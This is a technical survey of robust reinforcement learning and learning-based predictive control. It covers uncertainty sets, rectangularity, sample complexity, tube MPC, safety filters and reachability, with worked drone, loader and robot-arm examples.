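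With 1,000 possible next states instead of two, the 95% quantile rises from 3.84 to about 1,074, so getting the same radius takes about 280 times as many trials of each action. The confidence level applies to each state-action pair separately. With 10,000 pairs and 95% sets, the designer should expect about 500 sets to exclude the true transition probabilities. Making such errors rare across all the pairs requires an $\omega$ much closer to 1.

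The minimum over all distributions in the set looks expensive to compute, but it reduces to a search over a single number $\beta$:

$$\min_{D(p\|\hat p)\le t} \mathbb{E}_p[V] \;=\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\left\{ -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\!\left[e^{-V/\beta}\right] - \beta t \right\}.$$

*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) therefore states that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

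### What each distance lets in

Alternatives to KL divergence include total variation and the chi-square divergence. Total variation measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of $\sigma$, the adversary moves up to $\sigma$ of probability from the best next states to the worst one. The chi-square divergence, $\sum (p-\hat p)^2/\hat p$, divides the square of each change by the original probability and adds up the results. For a small radius $\sigma$, the worst-case expected value is the mean under $\hat p$ minus $\sqrt{\sigma \cdot \text{variance}}$.

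The choice can change the decision. Suppose the designer uses one radius for both actions and sets it so that A's worst failure rate is again 0.10.

| Distance | Radius | Worst failure rate of B | Worst value of B | Robust choice (A's worst value is 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.060 | −2.0 | A |
| KL divergence | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.4 | B |
| Chi-square | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.7 | B |

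Moving 0.05 of probability doubles A's failure rate but multiplies B's by six. The other two distances measure change relative to the nominal probability, so rare failures stay fairly rare. The right choice of distance depends on whether B's 1% failure rate is well established or a guess, which can't be determined mathematically.

*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) points out that sets based on KL divergence and its relatives, including chi-square, contain only transitions that the nominal model already treats as possible. Sets based on total variation or on Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart states are, do not have this restriction. If a simulator does not model a jammed rotor, planning against a KL set of any radius will not prepare the policy for one. The same problem arises when the nominal model is estimated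 from data. If an action has not failed in 100 trials, the KL set contains only a failure rate of zero, even though an action that fails 3% of the time would get through 100 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

Total variation has the opposite problem. With a radius of 0.01, the adversary can send a drone from any state straight to its worst state with probability 0.01 at every decision. At 50 decisions a second, the drone would crash every two seconds on average.

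### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation minimises separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the adversary's choice of distribution for one state and action never restricts its choice for another, so that every combination of allowed distributions is an allowed model. This property is called rectangularity, or $(s,a)$-rectangularity when the choices are separate for every state-action pair. Iyengar described it as a kind of independence assumption and warned that it is not always appropriate.

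For example, suppose a delivery drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, and that a leg fails with probability 0.10 against the wind and 0.02 with it. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone flies one leg against it and one with it, so the chance that at least one leg fails is $1 - 0.90 \times 0.98$, or about 12%. A rectangular set also allows a headwind in both directions, which cannot occur in a steady wind, so the policy has to plan for a 19% chance of failure.

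Dropping the impossible combinations makes the problem intractable in general, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so with every known algorithm the running time can grow explosively with the size of the problem. A shared unknown such as the wind affects many states, and the value that does most harm in one may help in another. The worst case must therefore be found for all the states together, which becomes a search through a vast number of combinations when there are many shared unknowns. The best policy may also have to randomise and remember the past. A designer who solves the rectangular problem anyway still gets a valid guarantee, because the enlarged set contains the original one, but the guarantee is lower than it needs to be.

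Wiesemann and colleagues also studied a compromise, $s$-rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions available there. Suppose a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right for a reward of 10, with 100 subtracted if it fails. A crosswind makes one side fail with probability 0.10 and the other with probability 0.02, and the adversary chooses the wind's direction. Always choosing the same side has a worst-case value of 0. Tossing a coin fails with probability 0.06 in either wind, so it is worth 4. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the adversary could set the failure probability to 0.10 on both sides at once, and tossing a coin would gain nothing.

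Methods built on the Bellman equation cannot go much beyond this compromise. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that if the equation gives the correct worst-case value for every policy, the problem has an equivalent form with an $s$-rectangular set.

Rectangularity also lets the adversary change the model from one time step to the next, although a drone's mass normally stays constant during a flight. Iyengar proved that, for a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the worst case is no worse when the model can change than when it must stay constant. But when the model is unknown and constant, a policy that learns during operation can outperform every such fixed policy. The robust Bellman equation does not account for the benefit of learning, so its solution is robust but does not adapt to the actual model.

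### How much data the proofs require

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is the same problem, except that the designer does not know the nominal probabilities and can only draw samples from them. Its sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices, with high probability, to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Shi and colleagues published sharp results for two distances in 2023, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives them in their current form. The results assume a favorable setting, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator can start from any state with any action. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total numbers of samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

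| Uncertainty set | Samples that suffice |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Total variation, radius $\sigma$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Chi-square, radius $\sigma$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\dfrac{\max\{\sqrt\sigma,\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}\right)$ |

A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better for total variation. For chi-square, the lower bound has $\sigma$ in place of $\max\{\sqrt\sigma,\sigma\}$, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds at intermediate radii. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the total variation problem needs about a tenth of the data and the chi-square problem needs between 11 and 33 times as much.

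Surprisingly, a robust policy can take fewer samples to learn than an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the robust values of different states being close together when $\sigma$ is large compared with $1-\gamma$. An adversary that can send the system from any state to the worst one leaves little difference in value between good and bad states, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

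A chi-square uncertainty set can amplify small estimation errors. Suppose that a failure costs 100 and has a true nominal probability of 0.001, but the learner has seen no failures and estimates the probability as zero. This error changes the ordinary value by 0.1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, however, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.011 but cannot raise a probability of zero, so the robust value is wrong by about 1.1.

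Rare events also increase the bound that Lu and colleagues prove for learning a policy when the long-run average replaces discounted reward. The bound grows with $1/p_\wedge^2$, where $p_\wedge$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a thousand, this factor is a million. The result covers both kinds of rectangularity and four families of distance.

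All these bounds measure how accurately the learner has estimated the nominal model and the worst models near it. They don't show whether the set contains an accurate model of the real machine.

### Learning from one stream of experience

A physical system cannot be restarted in an arbitrary state, and a full table of transition probabilities requires storing $S^2A$ numbers. Q-learning avoids both problems in ordinary reinforcement learning. It keeps one estimate for each state-action pair and, after each step, moves the estimate for the pair just visited towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This target is correct on average because the next state is sampled from the nominal model.

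The worst-case value is harder to estimate from samples. If a learner puts a single observed next state into the KL formula above, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving only the ordinary value of that state and a constant penalty. Roy and colleagues avoided this by letting the adversary make changes that do not depend on the unknown nominal probabilities. Some of these changes produce impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1, and the convergence proof requires $\gamma(1+b) < 1$, where $b$ measures the excess. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $b$ must be below about 0.01, and even at $b = 0.005$ the proof allows an error of up to 98% of the largest value in the table.

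Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, removed the condition by choosing a more convenient set. Their adversary replaces a fixed share $R$ of every next-state distribution with anything it likes. The worst replacement is always the worst state, so the target for the update needs only the observed next state $s'$:

$$r + \gamma(1-R)\,V(s') + \gamma R\,\min_{x} V(x).$$

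Wang and Zou proved that this converges about as fast as ordinary Q-learning. But the formula's last term is the same for every state and action, so once the values have converged, it doesn't affect which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-R)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, the new factor is 0.891, which shortens the effective planning horizon from about 100 decisions to 9. The small drone described earlier needs about 11 decisions to stop from 2 metres per second, so this form of robustness could make its braking less cautious.

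For total variation, Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, imitate the adversary directly. When the observed next state has a high value, their algorithm may replace it with a bad state, so that the altered samples follow the worst distribution in the set. It needs only $SA$ numbers of memory, and the main term of its sample bound, in the version revised in October 2026, is

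$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time that the recorded behaviour spends on its least-visited state-action pair. An earlier bound for a single stream of data, for chi-square sets, grew with the ninth power of $1/\mu_{\min}$. If the rarest pair takes up one step in a million, the new dependence contributes a factor of $10^6$ and the old one a factor of $10^{54}$.

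### Continuous states

A table of values quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates make twelve numbers, and dividing each into only ten steps gives $10^{12}$ states. Practical methods therefore approximate the value function with a formula that has adjustable parameters, often a neural network.

Li and colleagues explain why the two usual ways of fitting such a formula can fail in the robust case. The first minimises the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, but the inner minimum makes this problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck. The second alternates a Bellman update with a projection back onto the available formulas. The update shrinks the largest error over all states while the projection shrinks an average error, so the combination may shrink neither. The estimates can then diverge,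 even when the formula is linear in its parameters.

Earlier convergence proofs ruled this out with strong assumptions. One required every transition to be at most $1/\gamma$ times as likely under any model in the set as under the nominal model. Action A's failure rate could double from 0.05 to 0.10, so the condition would hold only for $\gamma$ below 0.5. Another limited the set's size to the order of $1-\gamma$.

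Li and colleagues avoid both restrictions by giving the set more structure. The designer supplies a finite number of complete simulators, such as one per wind condition, and in each state the adversary chooses a mixture of them. The adversary then faces an ordinary decision problem whose actions are the mixing weights. The method needs only sample runs from the simulators, and the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate. The convergence proof covers linear approximation with finitely many actions, and leaves an error that depends on how well the linear formula can represent the true values.

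### Over-caution and the replies to it

The standard criticism of robust planning is that it sacrifices too much performance to guard against models that are very unlikely or even impossible. The examples of a headwind in both directions and a crash every two seconds support this criticism. Supporters have responded in several ways, each changing a different part of the problem.

Risk-averse objectives replace the hard boundary of the set with a price. The adversary may choose any distribution but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from the nominal model. The worst case is then

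$$\min_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[X] + \beta\,D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\right\} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\!\left[e^{-X/\beta}\right]$$

for a random reward $X$. This is the exponential average of risk-sensitive control, now calculated under the nominal model alone. In the two-action example, $\beta = 200$ gives 3.6 for A and 2.7 for B, while $\beta = 100$ gives 1.8 and 2.3. The designer can therefore adjust the caution smoothly. In exchange, the promise is harder to check, because there is no longer a set of failure rates that an engineer could compare with measurements.

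*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* softens the worst case in another way, by using several nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level. Suppose A's failure rate is at most 0.06 with 80% confidence and at most 0.10 with certainty, and for B the limits are 0.015 and 0.02. The worst average failure rate is then $0.8\times0.06 + 0.2\times0.10 = 0.068$ for A and 0.016 for B. A is worth 3.2 and B 2.4, so A is again the better choice. This result depends on the 80% figure, which needs its own evidence.

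Coupled sets exclude the impossible combinations. The mixture sets of Li and colleagues do this for the actions within a state, because one wind condition determines the effect of every action. But the adversary may still pick a new mixture in each state, so the drone can meet a headwind both ways on its round trip.

Adaptive budgets leave the set's form alone and change its size during training. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small KL radius $\epsilon$ and enlarge it as the policy improves. They use the $\beta$ of the KL formula as a signal, since it measures how much value a slightly larger set would cost:

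$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \epsilon} = -\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^*].$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the best $\beta$ for each state-action pair. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average $\beta^*$ of 0.5, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.01 lowers the worst-case value by about 0.5. When this drop is large, the radius grows more slowly or shrinks. In simulated control tasks, the method earned 24.1% more reward on average under perturbations than the alternatives tested. The update rule balances the drop in value against the distance from the target radius, so on its own it settles below the target whenever increasing the radius still lowers the worst-case value. A policy trained this way may therefore have been trained against a smaller set of models than the designer specified.

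These replies give the designer finer control over how to handle the uncertainty, but the designer still has to decide how large it is.

### Where the proofs stop

If the true model lies outside the set, the promised value no longer holds, but it does not necessarily collapse. Suppose that in every state the true next-state distribution is within total variation $\eta$ of some distribution in a rectangular set. The policy's value then falls short of the promise by at most

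$$\frac{\gamma\,\eta}{1-\gamma}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min}),$$

where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the policy's highest and lowest state values under that nearby model. This is little comfort for long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\eta$ of only 0.01 permits a loss of 99% of the gap between the best and worst states.

Collecting more data does not fix this if the data come from conditions unlike those in deployment. When the conditions match, the radius can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observed transitions. Li and colleagues note that when conditions change, or when a policy moves from simulation to hardware, the radius has to cover an error that $N$ does not measure. Physical knowledge is also hard to translate into a radius. For example, if gusts arrive at random, an increase from 1 to 2 a minute gives a KL divergence of 0.39, while an increase from 100 to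 101 gives 0.005, although both add one gust a minute.

The convergence proofs described here do not cover deep networks. For nonlinear approximation, Roy and colleagues prove convergence only to a local minimum of an error measure. Wang and Zou prove only that their policy-evaluation method for large state spaces converges to a point where the gradient of its error measure is zero. Neither result bounds the gap between the final estimate and the true worst-case value. Satheesh and colleagues use one network for the policy and another for $\beta$, and they average $\beta$ over data from the training simulator, although their formula calls for the worst model in the set. With exact expectations, a wrong $\beta$ would make the value estimate too cautious, because the KL formula takes a maximum over $\beta$, but errors in the value network can make the estimate too cautious or not cautious enough.

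Even the tabular results fail if some states are unexplored. Jiao and Li's bound is infinite if the recorded behaviour never tries some action in some state, because $\mu_{\min}$ is then zero. Operators keep real machines away from their limits, so a flight log is likely to have the fewest samples where a wrong action does the most damage. A simulator can supply the missing samples, but its equations may be least accurate near those limits.

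## Predictive control that keeps a trusted model beside a learned one

In a deep version of a robust Markov decision process, the robustness depends on learned values whose errors have no known bound. Predictive control can avoid this problem by using a learned model to predict which commands would perform well and a simpler model with a stated error bound to determine which are allowed.

### Planning at every step

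Model predictive control (MPC) finds each command by planning ahead. At every time step, the controller uses a model $f$ to search for the best sequence of $N$ commands from the current state:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} J \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal X,\;\; u_i\in\mathcal U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal T.$$

Here $J$ is the cost of the plan, $\mathcal X$ the set of permitted states and $\mathcal U$ the set of commands that the actuators can deliver. The controller applies only the first command, measures the new state and plans again.

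The terminal set $\mathcal T$ compensates for the plan's limited length. It contains states from which some known controller can keep the system within its limits forever, such as hovering at a permitted height. Without it, a five-step plan could let the braking drone described earlier descend from 75 centimetres to 55, which is above its 50-centimetre floor but too low for it to stop in time.

### Two models in one controller

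Ordinary MPC enforces limits on the predicted states, which differ from the real ones if the model is wrong. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, write the real system as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+g(x_t,u_t),\qquad g(x,u)\in\mathcal W.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ form the nominal model, and the function $g$ is everything that model leaves out. This function may be nonlinear and unknown, but its values must stay inside a known bounded set $\mathcal W$.

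The controller runs two predictions from the same measured state with the same commands:

$$\tilde x_{i+1}=A\tilde x_i+Bu_i+\mathcal O(\tilde x_i,u_i)\;\;\text{(learned)},\qquad \bar x_{i+1}=A\bar x_i+Bu_i\;\;\text{(nominal)}.$$

The correction $\mathcal O$ estimates $g$ and improves as data arrive. It can come from any statistical method, including a neural network. The cost depends on the learned prediction $\tilde x$, and the limits apply to the nominal prediction $\bar x$.

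Because the nominal prediction ignores $g$, the real state will drift away from it. A feedback rule $K$ pulls the real state back, so the deviation after $i$ steps lies in the set

$$\mathcal R_i=\mathcal W\oplus(A+BK)\mathcal W\oplus\dots\oplus(A+BK)^{i-1}\mathcal W,$$

where $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The sets $\mathcal R_1, \mathcal R_2, \dots$ form a tube around the planned path. The controller then tightens each limit by the width of the tube:

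$$\bar x_i\in\mathcal X\ominus\mathcal R_i,\qquad u_i\in\mathcal U\ominus K\mathcal R_i,\qquad \bar x_N\in\Omega\ominus\mathcal R_N.$$

The operation $\ominus$ keeps only the points of the first set that stay inside it when any element of the second set is added. $\Omega$ is the terminal set, in which the feedback rule alone keeps the system within its limits under every disturbance in $\mathcal W$.

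### One step in numbers

Let the system be $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+g_t$, with the limit $|x|\le 1$ and an assumed bound $|g_t|\le 0.1$. The nominal prediction $x_t+u_t$ must then stay at or below 0.9. Suppose that $x=0.5$, the target is 0.85, and a badly trained model predicts a constant $g_t=-0.25$. The controller would need $u=0.6$ to reach the target under the learned model, but the nominal prediction would then be 1.1. The tightened limit caps $u$ at 0.4, so the real state lands between 0.8 and 1.0, within the limit despite the learned model's error.

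If the real error is 0.3, the same command can move the state to 1.2. The theorem assumes an error of at most 0.1, so it neither covers this case nor guarantees recovery from it. The next predicted state must again be at most 0.9, so the controller needs $u\le-0.3$. If the actuator cannot deliver that, the planning problem has no solution.

Over several steps, the feedback rule determines how much of the permitted range is left. With $K=-0.5$, half of any deviation remains after each step, so the margins are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, always below 0.2. Without feedback, the margin grows by 0.1 per step and takes up the whole permitted range after ten steps.

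The proof that the limits continue to hold reuses the old plan. After one step, dropping the old plan's first command and adding the plain feedback rule at the end gives a new plan. In the example, an error of 0.1 changes the first state of the new plan by 0.1, the next by 0.05, and later ones by less. The old plan kept a margin of 0.15 for its second state, which is now one step away. The error uses up 0.05 of that margin, leaving the 0.1 required for a one-step prediction. The same subtraction works at every later step, and the definition of $\Omega$ covers the end of the plan. So if a permitted plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the real state stays within its limits.

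This argument does not involve the learned correction. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* (2021) makes the separation clearer with a variant that applies the invariant set to the first predicted state instead of the last. If the next nominal state is in $\Omega\ominus\mathcal W$, the real next state must be in $\Omega$, and the proof takes only a few lines.

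Aswani and colleagues apply the limits to the trusted model, even though the learned model should be more accurate, because the learned model's predictions may be poor and its worst-case error is larger. If the true correction and the learned one can each be anything up to 0.1 in either direction, the learned model can be wrong by 0.2, and the margin would have to double. Because the limits apply to the trusted model, the margins never shrink, however good the learned model becomes. Aswani and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied data and a suitable estimator, the commands converge to those of a controller that knows the true dynamics but has to obey the same tightened limits.

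### Buildings, a quadrotor and a jet engine

Aswani and colleagues tested the method in two buildings. The learned part estimated the heat from people, equipment and sunlight using only temperature readings. In a single room with ordinary household heating and cooling equipment, the method used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler ones. In a seven-floor university building, it saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. These savings are large, but comparing the method with a thermostat does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of planning ahead. The tests also were not safety-critical, because a slightly overheated room endangers nobody.

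In the quadrotor experiments, which are more relevant to safety, an estimator corrected the entries of $A$ and $B$ during flight. The drone overshot less and settled faster than with ordinary linear MPC, and it caught ping-pong balls that a person threw. The researchers then made the estimator unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the drone still did not hit the ground. This directly tests the central claim, although they don't report how many runs they did, and the test covered only a bad learned model and not an error outside $\mathcal W$.

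The third test was a simulated jet-engine compressor, in which the air flow can start to oscillate and damage the engine. The learned correction was a weighted average of nearby past errors.

| Controller | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- |
| Linear MPC | 0.3 s |
| Nonlinear MPC with the exact equations | 0.4 s |
| Learning-based MPC | 0.9 s |

Learning-based MPC reached the target faster than linear MPC and performed as well as nonlinear MPC. However, the simulation used a sampling time of 0.01. If that is in seconds, each decision took 90 times as long as real-time use allows.

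The compressor test also shows how hard it is to obtain $\mathcal W$. The researchers calculated a bound on the linearisation error from the true nonlinear equations and added a "subjectively-chosen" safety margin to cover numerical errors. An engineer with a real engine would not have those equations in exact form, though the researchers present it as an advantage that the engineer does not have to model the nonlinearities. They suggest using the residuals from model fitting instead, but these cover only the conditions in the data.

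### From a controller to a filter

In this design the predictive controller does all the planning, so there is no place for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, kept the tightened limits and replaced the cost. Given the policy's proposed command $u_L$, their filter solves

$$\min_{u}\;\|u_L-u\|\quad\text{such that } u \text{ begins a plan that ends in a known safe set.}$$

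If $u_L$ begins such a plan, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest command that does. It also stores the rest of the plan as a backup. If a later problem has no solution, the machine follows the stored plan into the safe set, where a simple controller takes over. The proof holds for any policy, including an untrained one, provided the disturbances stay in the assumed set. Other filters compute the safe set beforehand, by solving a game against the disturbance or using a barrier function, whereas this one only has to find one safe plan at a time.

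A safety filter need not look as far ahead as the policy it protects. In *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) point out that a car needs only a short plan to confirm that it can still brake, while comfortable driving requires looking much further ahead. Separating the filter from the policy also lets the policy learn from rewards that have no formula, which a predictive controller could not optimise.

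They tested a probabilistic version on a simulated car that learned to follow a winding path on a road two metres wide. The filter planned three seconds ahead, using a model and error set based on 30 seconds of driving data. The car left the road in many of its first 30 attempts without the filter, but in none with it. The filter made learning slightly slower and the final policy slightly worse. Its target was a 98% probability of staying on the road at each step. That would allow the car to be off the road for an average of 72 seconds in every hour, so the simulated result was much better than the guarantee.

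### Getting the error bound from data

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their original filter on a simulated mass and spring whose model parameters were wrong by 20%. They computed the tube from 600 measurements of the prediction error and report that it covers all possible errors with probability 0.97. The proposition they cite supports only the weaker claim, with about 98% confidence, that at most 1.5% of errors drawn in the same way as the measurements fall outside the range the tube was built for. That claim no longer applies if the spring weakens after the measurements are taken.

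A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, allows the margin to vary from place to place. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, assume that

$$|\mu(x,u)-g(x,u)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x,u),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted model error and $\sigma$ its uncertainty. Margins are narrow where the system has collected data and wide elsewhere, so they shrink with experience, unlike those of Aswani and colleagues. The resulting guarantee is also stronger than one per time step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never violates a limit at any time.

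The proof requires $\beta=B+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$, where $\lambda$ measures the sensor noise, $\gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about $g$, and $B$ limits how complicated $g$ can be. The engineer has to supply $B$ without knowing $g$. Koller and colleagues thought the theoretical value might be too cautious and fixed $\beta$ at 2 in their experiments, so they tested the algorithm without the value the proof requires.

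Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, and Koller and colleagues limited theirs to 150 points. Deep reinforcement learning more often uses an ensemble of neural networks trained to predict the same thing, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of missing data. Gronauer (2024), in *Contributions to the Adoption of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Real-World Robotics*, found that a predictive filter with an ensemble reduced violations but made control more conservative, and that adding known physics improved the filter.

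Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, call such earlier filters heuristic, because a plan could pass through regions where the networks were only guessing. Their own filter excludes those regions. For a single state variable, it requires

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}+\sigma^2_{\text{disagreement}}}\ge\xi$$

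at every point along the plan. The ratio is 1 when the networks agree perfectly and one half when they disagree by as much as the system's natural randomness. On standard simulated benchmarks, the filter made exploration substantially safer than earlier neural-network filters did, and performance matched that of ordinary model-based learning.

The proof assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias wherever its uncertainty is low enough. But networks trained on the same data can make the same error, and their agreement would then be misleading. The benchmark tests also used a simplified version of the filter, so the results support the general idea more than the theorem.

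### When the closest safe command is a poor one

A filter that does not account for the task can stop a system from achieving anything. Koller and colleagues give an example with $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, where $u$ is −1, 0 or 1 and $x$ must not be negative. The reward is highest at $x=-1$, which is forbidden, and second highest at $x=1$. From $x=0$, the policy outputs $u=-1$, and the filter changes this to the closest safe command, $u=0$. The system then stays at $x=0$ forever, although moving to $x=1$ would have been safe and earned a higher reward.

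To remedy this, they plan two paths that share the first command, one to carry out the task and one to return to the safe set. They compared this with a controller that used the same kind of model and required the limits to hold with a fixed probability, but had no return path. The task was to drive a simulated cart along a rail without dropping the pole balanced on it or overshooting the end. The table gives results for task paths of different lengths, each with a two-step return path.

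| Steps in the task plan | Crashes without a return path | Crashes with a return path | Final cost without | Final cost with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With short task plans, the safe controller barely made progress, but with 15-step plans, the safety measures reduced performance by only 7%. Each percentage comes from 48 runs, so a measured crash rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also designed the backup controller using the cart's true equations, which would not be available for a real machine.

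Filtering a deep policy is more complicated when the policy offers several options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) therefore considers all of the options in a single optimisation. Filtering each option separately would also work, but it requires one optimisation per option at every step. In one of the paper's simulated episodes, the unfiltered policy followed its initially preferred route, to the right, and collided after about five seconds.

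### Filters on real machines

*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed controller for a 23.2-ton loader that bends in the middle to steer. The loader has no sensors for the engaged gear or the hydraulic pressures, so an accurate physical model is not feasible. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network on recorded driving to imitate the machine, then used it as a simulator to train the controller by reinforcement learning. The controller ran on the real loader without further training.

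The filter predicts the behaviour of the machine together with its learned speed controller, rather than the machine alone, which reverses the usual relationship between the trusted model and the policy. Because the controller handles the complicated dynamics, the filter needs only simple equations with a conservative margin. It also penalises departures from the planned path over the whole horizon, for both halves of the loader, so the machine returns to its route after an intervention. In simulation, the filter avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to the route than existing filters. Roullier and colleagues report that the complete system ran in real time on the actual loader under production conditions and kept it precise and safe. However, if wear or a change of soil alters the speed controller's performance, the filter's simple model also becomes wrong, and only the margin protects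 the machine.

A robot-arm experiment had less reassuring results. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives MPC a learned estimate of how close each state is to unavoidable failure. The arm's payload weighed 7.5 kilograms, but the model assumed 6.8. The method kept 80% of runs safe, compared with 30% for plain MPC and 40% for a safety filter. A fifth of its runs were still unsafe, even with stricter speed limits than in simulation.

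Filters can also improve performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a deep policy planned an 18-second drift for a car. The filter reduced the average sideways error by 26% and the average heading error by about 42%, but speed tracking got slightly worse. The filtered planner also needed 3.6 times less computation than the MPC planner it was compared with.

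### Computing time, measurements and a feasible start

A filter must finish computing before the next command is due. Roullier and colleagues run theirs four times a second, above a speed controller that runs a hundred times a second. At 2 metres per second, the loader travels half a metre between safety decisions, so the margin has to allow for that distance.

A controller can save time by checking a complete plan from a neural network instead of searching for one. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds per decision for a simulated robot arm, with plans of 5 to 60 steps. Without the filter that checks their plans, the networks violated limits in 0.6% to 7% of episodes. The filtered networks never did in nominal tests, which do not probe model mismatch. The filter also required every proposal to lower the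 planned cost by a minimum amount. At first, only 4.4% of the arm policy's proposals passed this test, so the controller nearly always used the backup plan. A more flexible threshold raised the share to 97.1% and preserved the proof of convergence.

Another way is to train a network to imitate a robust predictive controller and then run the network alone. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the imitation error as an additional disturbance. In the one-line example, a network whose command can be off by 0.05 would lower the upper limit on the predicted state from 0.9 to 0.85. The controller's guarantees also hold for the network if its error stays within the bound at every state the system visits. With random disturbances, the guarantees become probabilistic.

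Most of the proofs also assume that the controller measures the full state. Aswani and colleagues can account for bounded sensor noise by enlarging $\mathcal W$, but they note that learning unknown dynamics while estimating unmeasured states is possible only in special cases. Covering the 70-centimetre height error described earlier would require a margin of the same size, and most indoor flights do not have that much room.

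Finally, the proofs assume that the machine starts in a state from which a safe plan exists, and show that one continues to exist after that. The designer also needs a backup controller before learning begins. A larger error bound makes both requirements harder to meet. With the feedback rule in the one-line example, raising the assumed error from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the margins take up nearly the whole permitted range, leaving no useful plan. Aswani and colleagues acknowledge that the terminal set can be empty. If it is, an engineer can improve the model, strengthen the actuators or assume a smaller error. Assuming a smaller error takes the least work but is the hardest option to justify.

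## Safe sets computed as a game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability determines in advance, for every state, whether the system can stay within its limits. A safety filter then only has to look up the current state, whereas a predictive filter searches for one safe plan at a time. The method handles nonlinear equations of motion and safe sets of any shape, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*).

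### A falling drone

Suppose a drone is falling at 2 m/s, and its full thrust gives a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s². It needs $v^2/2a = 0.4$ metres to stop. If unmodelled forces can add up to 1.5 m/s² of downward acceleration, the net braking acceleration can drop to 3.5 m/s², and the stopping distance rises to 0.57 metres. A filter designed for this worst case leaves the policy's commands unchanged until the drone is 0.57 metres above the floor, then applies full thrust.

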